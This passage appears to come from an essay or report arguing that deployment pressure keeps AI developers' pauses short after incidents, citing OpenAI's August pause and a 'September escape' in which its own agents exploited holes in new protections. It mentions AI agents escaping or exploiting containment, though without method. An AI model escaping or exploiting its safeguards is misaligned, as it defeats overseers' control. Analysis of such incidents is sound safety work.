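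A short pause doesn't show by itself whether a company fixed the problem quickly or gave up waiting. The September escape helps to show which happened at OpenAI. In August, OpenAI had decided that its new protections were good enough to restart its largest run, and within a month it was closing more holes. It may have made an honest mistake about a difficult engineering problem. But with more time, it could have had agents attack those protections before restarting the run, as it did in September.

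The evidence therefore strongly suggests that developers will stop after an incident, but it favors the view that deployment pressure will keep their pauses short. OpenAI paused in August for long enough to repair the weaknesses it knew about, but it restarted before finding others that its own agents could exploit.
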